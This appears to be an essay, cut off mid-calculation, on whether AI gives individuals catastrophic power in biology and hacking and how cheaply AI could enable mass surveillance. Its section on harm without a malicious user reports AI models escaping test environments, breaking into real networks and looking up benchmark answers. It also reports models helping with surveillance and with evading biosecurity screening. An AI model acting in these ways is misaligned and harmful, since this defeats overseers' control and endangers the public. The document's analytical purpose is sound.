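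Markus Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarises a record that the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre compiled from public sources. The record lists 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which private groups or individuals used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. In 284 of these, they carried out or attempted an attack. The known death toll is 546, though the true figure is probably higher. More than four in five of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved a biological agent. Every biological attack on the list since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person as an infection can.

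The other 309 events ended before an attack. They don't give an interception rate, because they include plots that the attackers abandoned as well as plots that the police stopped, and nobody can count the plots that were never discovered.

Binder also finds that the attacks came in waves, from Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Formal groups account for 64 per cent of all events and lone individuals for 14 per cent. This fits badly with the formula, which assumes each person decides independently. One organization can produce more attacks than many isolated, discontented individuals, but its members can inform on it, and the police can infiltrate it without watching the whole population.

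People who could kill everyone would not necessarily want to. Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has access to a "doomsday button". Only someone who wanted everyone to die, including themselves, would press it. Most states and political terrorists would therefore not press it. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change humanity rather than end it.

Torres and Bostrom seem to disagree about al-Qaeda because they have different weapons in mind. A group might use a bomb on an enemy city but refuse to release a plague that would kill its own supporters. Willingness to attack probably falls as the harm rises, and it should fall most steeply for harm that spreads by itself, because the attacker cannot aim it. A single estimate of how many people are willing, such as one in a million, can hardly be right for both an easily made bomb and a doomsday plague.

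The record of past attempts may also leave out people who would be interested only in a doomsday weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of negative utilitarians, who think the aim of morality is to reduce suffering. Someone who took that idea to its extreme might welcome a quick end to all life but have no reason to release gas on a train. Binder's data would not include such a person, or anyone who would be drawn to such an attack only after seeing one carried out. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give many people the idea.

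Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He wants researchers to ask which experiences turn people into mass killers, and he hopes some could be talked out of it. He is most hopeful about people radicalized by a totalitarian regime, since their opposition to it suggests they still have a moral sense to appeal to. He also suspects that even a Type-1 weapon would require a minimum number of people working together, which would make plots easier to discover.

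If surveillance radicalizes people, as he fears, p and r are not independent. Cameras that raised the interception rate from 98 to 99 per cent but also doubled the number of attackers would leave the number of successful attacks unchanged.

### Rare and usually incompetent

Sceptics can argue from this record that people who want to kill on a vast scale are very rare and that most of them are bad at it. Binder reports that the attackers on the list generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon, and the few that exist are crimes involving insiders, whom a laboratory could screen without ubiquitous surveillance. Ideologically motivated events have also become less frequent since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017, even though biological tools improved a great deal over that time.

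Predictions that amateurs would soon catch up have a poor record too. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a "myth" that do-it-yourself biology could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. It cites a 2003 article announcing that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 one that imagined practically anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage.

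Attackers can be incompetent with much simpler weapons too. Torres recalls that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 shot and killed 13 people, but the propane bombs they had built, which might have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, failed to explode.

Torres uses the same case to make the opposite point. The Columbine attackers were willing to kill hundreds of people and to die themselves, but their equipment limited them. Torres expects technology to remove that limit. Suppose that one person in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe, and that one in a thousand of those is able to. In a world of 8 billion people, that is eight people. If the technology becomes so easy to use that all the willing are able, the number rises to 8,000, without anyone becoming more hostile. A long record of failed attacks with difficult weapons is therefore little reason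 to expect attacks with easy ones to fail.

This is a good reply, but it works only to the extent that a tool removes the obstacle that was stopping people. An attacker also has to persist for months, keep quiet and avoid falling out with accomplices, and better equipment does not necessarily help with that. A diagram in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows each attacker on a ladder with some rungs missing, a few of which AI can now supply. Somebody who lacks one rung gains far more from such help than somebody who lacks six. An easier tool also does not make willing people more common, except perhaps by making the idea more tempting. The sceptics' evidence therefore supports a low value for p, with much doubt about how low, but it is almost no guide to q for a weapon that does not yet exist.

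### Four technologies compared

None of the technologies people worry about today has all seven properties. Nuclear weapons have the first but few of the others. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

Cyberattack tools are almost the reverse. Large numbers of people can use them with equipment most households already own. Bostrom finds that malicious hackers have many of the motives he expects in people who would set off an easy bomb, including extortion, ideology and curiosity. Some hackers have already cut off a city's services to demand a ransom. But their attacks do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, and he thinks this is why so many more people are willing to carry them out.

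Many people could get hold of an armed drone, but a single drone can kill only a few people. Devastating a country would take many thousands of them, and it is hard to buy and arm that many without anyone noticing. Bostrom mentions that vast swarms of killer drones might one day tempt states to strike first, but watching private citizens would do little to prevent that.

Engineered pathogens come closest to the easy bomb. Their harm can spread by itself, and the work of making them resembles medical research. So far, not many people are able to make them. If that changed, the argument for surveillance would become much stronger.

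The ratings below are rough judgements about attacks by private actors, not states. A "high" rating means the property makes an attack harder to prevent or survive without watching people.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattack tools | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per incident | High: one bomb can destroy a city | Very uncertain: anything from a failed release to billions of deaths | Low to medium: so far mostly lost money and interrupted services | Low for one drone, higher for a large swarm |
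| Number of people able to act | Low: no known private group | Medium: perhaps tens of thousands, but experts disagree | High | High for one drone, low for a large swarm |
| Ubiquity of ingredients | Low: the key material is scarce and under guard | Medium: common in laboratories, with some controls | High: a computer and a connection | Medium: drones are on open sale, explosives mostly are not |
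| Short or hidden preparation | Low: years of work at large sites | Medium to high: lengthy, but possible in a small space | High: indoors and sometimes quick | Medium: quick for one drone, slow for thousands |
| Resemblance to innocent activity | Medium: power stations also need enriched uranium | High: medical research uses the same skills | High: security testers use the same tools | High until somebody adds a weapon |
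| Harm that spreads by itself | Low: fallout drifts but does not multiply | High if contagious | Medium: some malicious programs copy themselves | Low |
| Lack of defence after release | High: little can be done after detonation | Medium to high: vaccines and masks help if they arrive in time | Low to medium: backups and repairs limit most damage | Medium: defenders can jam or shoot down some drones, but have little time |

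## Does advanced AI give individuals this kind of destructive power?

AI can supply knowledge but not materials such as plutonium, so it is most likely to help attackers with engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the added ability that a tool gives someone attempting a harmful task. In 2025 and 2026, they found a great deal of uplift in hacking. In biology, they found a lot for tasks done on a computer but, so far, not much for laboratory work.

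### Biology on the screen and at the bench

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some beginners a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and others only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) did this with eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same study, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully.

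The largest trial of hands-on work had a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other half had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group any laboratory technique. The main test was a series of three tasks that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

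Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced the chance of success) to 2.6.

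So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a huge effect. Righetti, one of its senior authors, had estimated that AI might multiply the number of people able to engineer a virus about elevenfold, but the mid-2025 models gave beginners nothing close to that.

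The trial also gives some evidence against relying on inexperience as a barrier, because five people finished with neither AI nor a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain only through practice, covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the steps and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project, so the people who finished were still a long way from making a weapon.

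A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21 per cent) succeeded. The later paper found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong recommendations, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If better advice had put all 60 people who attempted the task on the right path, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is generous, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at the lab work.

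AI companies classify their own models by risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rates its newest flagship model "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical", a more serious level, for cybersecurity. The ratings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in November. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025, "High" in biology meant that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI may assign the rating as a precaution, as it did for GPT-5 in August 2025, when it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Participants in the Massachusetts trial had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. A "High" rating is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards, but it does not establish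 that beginners can now make a weapon.

### Cyberattack

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can do the whole job itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

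According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured GPT-6.2 Astra because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start.

Criminals are using AI too. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that rely on AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They work faster, more persistently and at lower cost than before. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and good security practice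 would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The damage ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders spot them. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

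The lack of novelty may not last either. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Most of the criminals in the NCSC's account seem to use weaker tools on old flaws, so their record may reflect the tools they can get more than the abilities of the best models.

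### Which obstacles has AI removed?

An attacker needs information, practical skill, materials and the will to carry out the attack. AI has made information much easier to get in both hacking and biology. In hacking, it has also taken over much of the skilled work, because that work is done on a computer. In biology, it has so far helped a little with practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

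Materials matter little in hacking, but a biological attacker still has to obtain them and find somewhere to work. The controlled trial left out both steps. AI might still help by saving time. If Righetti is right that half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, an assistant that halved the work would double the number who persist, even if it taught them nothing new.

AI has probably changed intent least. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals, but highly likely to make the groups faster and more efficient. Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, but it is unclear from such a question whether the person asking is a terrorist, a student or someone testing the filter.

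A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on intent. Jia and colleagues cite about 131,500 American degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, or about 1.3 million over a decade at that rate. If AI made all of these graduates able to engineer a virus, and 0.03 in a million tried each year, which is Righetti's guess for science graduates, there would be about one attempt every 25 years. If one in a million tried each year, there would be more than one attempt a year.

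### Open-weight models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask. They can also leave out the filters, train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and keep their copy whatever the developer later decides.

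Whether a closed model helps with dangerous requests can depend heavily on its external filters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's external biological filters off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening that guards against dangerous biological orders. Versions with full safeguards refused every time, as did an updated version that OpenAI supplied later. Someone running a downloaded model could leave out the external filters and try to train away the refusals.

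Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model in the first place. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

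| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removals lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3. A hacker could get some of the lost ability by downloading DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot's restraint made its own release somewhat safer, but one company cannot keep the ability from spreading when its competitors publish their models.

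Open models lag further behind closed ones on some tasks than on others. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot reports that its open model K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only seven weeks earlier, at 58.2. In hacking, Moonshot says that its model remains behind the best closed ones. A lag gives defenders some time to use the stronger models to fix software flaws before attackers can download a similar model, but it has to be long enough for people to install the fixes.

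Size also limits who can run these models. K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has nearly three trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed. An ordinary laptop cannot hold that, so most users would have to rent computers, which controls on computing power might cover.

Developers often justify an open release by arguing that it adds little to what available models can already do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took this approach. The company gave beginners five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, and concluded that neither offered material uplift. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The reasoning is sensible for a single release, but successive releases can add a great deal together even if each adds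 little to the one before.

### How near is the threshold?

Those who think AI will soon give individuals this power point to how fast it is changing. In late November the NCSC wrote that attackers' AI tools gave them no new capability. A week later, on the day the AI Security Institute published its results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). The consultancy Booz Allen goes further, saying AI has already crossed a critical threshold from assisting hackers to running whole operations. In biology, Jia and colleagues warn against treating inexperience as a defence, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial with better models could find more uplift.

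On the other side, an article on AI and biological weapons in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology but saw no clear jump from earlier models. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says the danger from cyberattacks is growing because organizations have tolerated old weaknesses for too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

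The two sides often have different thresholds in mind. An agent that can break into a company without human help has crossed an important threshold, but cyberattacks are nowhere near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Where the flaws are old and known, repairing them is also a more direct remedy than watching everybody who owns a computer. A contagious pathogen could reach Bostrom's threshold. In biology, the two sides disagree largely about what stopped the beginners in Massachusetts. If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models will soon remove it, and may already have. But if the obstacle was mainly the work itself, along with getting the materials and persisting for months, progress on computer-based tests is a poor guide to the danger. The transcripts support bad advice as the explanation for one task out of several.

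### Danger without a malicious user

AI also fits Bostrom's hypothesis even without terrorists, because developers and states may be drawn into the kind of race he describes, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite its own warning about the model's hacking ability, and a month after a pause over safety. One release does not prove a race, and OpenAI may have judged its safeguards good enough. But OpenAI now also rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research. Everyone has more reason to hurry when being ahead helps a company get further ahead.

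AI agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that, in July 2026, found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Kimi K3 left a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These cases resemble Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, a disaster caused by mistake, although the harm so far has been small.

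Making everyone wear a freedom tag would do little about either problem. A few companies make the decision to release a model, usually in public, and a camera worn by an engineer during one of those tests would have shown only ordinary work. Inspectors would learn more from the test environments and data centres. Watching citizens might help if an agent needed people to do physical work, for example in a laboratory, because it would have to hire or deceive someone whom the police could notice, but an agent that attacks other computers does not need that help.

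## How cheap has AI made it to watch everyone?

Bostrom's freedom tag relies on software to pick out the few video feeds, among billions, that a human officer should look at. When he wrote in 2019, no software could do this well. A language model can now read and summarise everything one person writes and receives for about a dollar a year. Analysing continuous video would still cost well over a thousand dollars a year per person.

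### The Stasi's shortage of readers

States have usually found it easier to collect information than to find people to go through it. A machine can record a tapped telephone all day, but someone needs about an hour to listen to each hour of conversation. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to solve this problem with manpower. According to Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching notes from the German federal archives, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in October 1989 and about 180,000 informants. In a population of some 16.4 million, that was one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 91. Other counts differ slightly. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a new estimate of 189,000 informants, up from 174,000, and Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, gives a ratio of one informant for every 89 inhabitants.

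Even with these numbers, the Stasi did not watch people continuously. About a third of the staff did administrative, technical or medical work, and some 10,000 worked in foreign espionage. Informants typically met their handlers every few weeks, so the Stasi learned from them only what they had noticed, remembered and chosen to pass on. At the same ratios, the United States, with about 340 million people, would need 1.9 million secret police and 3.7 million informants.

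Researchers have a milder form of the same problem. *ReadingMachine* (2026) notes that people can produce ever more text but cannot read it all with the same care. It describes a system in which language models extract individual points from a large collection of documents, group them by meaning and combine them into themes. This lowers the cost enough to cover collections too large to review by hand. The paper is not about policing, but a police agency could apply the same method to intercepted messages.

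### How software replaces the reader

Speech recognition turns phone calls into searchable text. Face recognition turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. The operator chooses how close a match has to be, and a looser setting finds more of the wanted people but also flags more strangers. Other software links records, for example by matching a phone, a number plate and a bank card to the same person.

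Language models can do surveillance work that used to need a human reader. Older systems searched for keywords, so they might flag a review that said a film "bombed" and miss a plot discussed in ordinary words. A language model can take context into account, translate, summarize a month of messages in a paragraph and answer an officer's questions about them.

AI also makes it easier to build such a system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested the chatbot with requests for help with surveillance. ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests, which used no tricks to get round its safeguards, and treated designing infrastructure, profiling individuals and writing monitoring code as routine technical questions. Some of the designs might not have worked, but a small police force may no longer need to hire a specialist to draw up a plan.

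### The price of reading one person's messages

Suppose someone sends and receives 7,500 words a day by email, text and chat. That is about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to calculate charges. Each day, a model reads these messages along with 1,000 tokens of instructions, then writes 1,000 tokens for its reasoning and a short summary. Over a year, it reads about 4.0 million tokens and writes 0.37 million.

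DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charges $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output for its V4.1-Flash model outside peak hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. The yearly cost is therefore:

4.0 × $0.15 + 0.37 × $0.60 = about $0.82

The cost doubles at peak rates. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded the off-peak prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 26 November. Two days earlier, the marketplace price had dropped so low that the same year of reading would have cost 19 cents. It would cost about $2.12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the prices Google listed in August ($0.30 for input and $2.50 for output).

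A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour to read one American's messages for a day, and could cover 16 people in an eight-hour shift. Reading everything Americans write to one another would take about 21 million readers a day. DeepSeek's model could do it for about $280 million a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly $106 billion the United States spent on intelligence in 2024.

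Video is far more expensive. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* counted 258 tokens for each second of video, at one frame a second, and 25 for each second of sound in 2025. The costs below assume that these figures still apply to the newer Gemini model and that a recording covers 16 waking hours a day. The rows for sound and video exclude the cost of the model's replies.

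| What the model processes for a year | One person | United States (340 million people) | World (8.2 billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | $0.82 | $280 million | $6.7 billion |
| Messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2.12 | $720 million | $17 billion |
| Continuous sound, Gemini | $158 | $54 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Continuous sound and video, Gemini | $1,785 | $607 billion | $14.6 trillion |

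Using AI to monitor sound and video of everybody would cost about an eighth of world output. The cost per person is almost 13 times the $140 that Bostrom assumed, which also had to cover the tags and the officers. A simple detector could reduce the cost by discarding footage in which nothing happens. Analyzing only one frame every ten seconds would cut the cost of video from about $1,630 to $163 per person, but it would miss quick hand movements. If prices halved every year, even full monitoring would cost less than $140 per person within four years.

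The cost of having the model read messages leaves out some large expenses. The government also has to obtain the text in readable form, which encryption can prevent, store it, and employ people to follow up on what the model flags. If the model flagged one American in a thousand each day and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the work would take about 11,000 officers, allowing for days off. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.1 billion a year, four times as much as the model, so the cost of surveillance now depends more on how many flagged cases people have to check than on how much text there is.

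### What governments have already built

China has built the largest systems. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, more than half of them in China. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officers' reports and flags people for investigation. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and detained 706 as criminal suspects. The police did this more than five years before ChatGPT was released, and they still needed many officers to question people and make the arrests.

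In the United States, many separate agencies and companies hold the data. Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read number plates, said in 2025 that it operated in more than 5,000 communities and scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month, or about 60 for every American. That May, the news site 404 Media found that local and state police had searched Flock's network more than 4,000 times for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no formal contract with Flock at the time.

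Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology reported in *American Dragnet* (2022) that ICE could also obtain the driving licence data of three in four adults and had run face recognition on the licence photographs of about one in three. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to help select and track people for deportation.

American agencies can also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In 2024 the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data from phones and that its staff had searched the American part of that data five times in two and a half years. That is very few searches for such a database, but an agency that had an AI model go through all of it would not have to choose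 whom to look up.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in six countries, including Flock's cameras, the Xinjiang platform and the vans from which British police scan faces in the street. They found that many of the same features enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these to differ widely. Examples include police use of administrative records and officers who ignore the required human checks. Security agencies often run centralised systems without formal oversight. In a fragmented system such as Flock's, responsibility is spread among so many parties that nobody is accountable for the whole. Six cases chosen partly for their public documentation cannot show how common these features are, but they suggest that scattering data among many owners is a weak protection if the police can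 search all of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The purchase of data was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

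The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance and that it was illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, answered that some of it is legal. The government may buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it would not rule out mass surveillance. The administration also argued that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool they depend on. This argument is serious, but it applies better to military operations abroad than to surveillance of citizens at home.

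In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief in its support about how much data the department and other agencies collect. The courts disagreed:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out, but it may not punish the company more widely for refusing its terms.
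- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). It held that the department had enough evidence to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

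Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about everybody. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) complains that people's privacy therefore depends on the contracts companies negotiate, since Congress has not legislated. Contracts also protect people poorly once good models are open-weight, because a government can run such a model on its own computers, without a supplier who could refuse.

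### Does AI surveillance keep autocrats in power?

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2023, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest since the early 2010s, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, they used changes in the weather, which make protest more or less likely but have nothing to do with police budgets. Simply comparing places with many and few cameras would have been misleading, because the authorities buy cameras where they expect trouble. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies with police contracts also developed more commercial products and exported more, so government spending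 on political control helped to pay for better technology.

Xu Xu studied an earlier generation of digital surveillance in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2021. Chinese counties adopted the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not yet. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everybody reasonably content when they cannot tell opponents from supporters, and that surveillance lets them identify and arrest opponents instead.

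Both studies measure local unrest and repression, so they don't show that surveillance helps a regime last longer. Counts of unrest also depend on what gets reported, and officials who buy cameras may be better at suppressing news. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras. The police used phone data and face recognition to find some of them afterwards, but the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance seems to make protest rarer and more dangerous without making it impossible. None of this evidence covers language models that read everyone's messages, which would let a regime detect discontent before anyone protested.

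### What is still expensive or unreliable

A model can only analyse what some device has recorded. Streets, phones and shops produce plenty of data, but a shed or a private kitchen, where someone might prepare a weapon, may produce none. That is why Bostrom imagined people wearing the cameras. Each new camera also needs power, a connection and repairs.

Errors have become less frequent, but they still matter at this scale. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live face recognition scanned about three million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts, eight of them involving black people. The system matched faces against a prepared list, in daylight and at close range, which is much easier than judging from a conversation whether a stranger is dangerous. Language models can misclassify a joke as a threat, and an officer who reads only the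 summary may not notice. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family after face recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, even though a person was supposed to check the result.

Some people leave few records. Osama bin Laden lived in a Pakistani town for years with no telephone or internet connection, and American intelligence found him by following a courier. A state can respond by treating such people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch examined the Xinjiang platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that the authorities regarded people as suspicious if they rarely spoke to their neighbours or avoided using their front door.

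## Would watching everyone stop the attacks?

A government that could watch everyone would still have to tell plotters from other people. Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people, and some of the most dangerous people would be well placed to avoid detection.

### One true alarm in a thousand

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million gives 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion. Suppose that software screens everybody once, catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other people:

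- True alarms: 8,000 × 0.99 = 7,920
- False alarms: 7,999,992,000 × 0.001 = about 8 million

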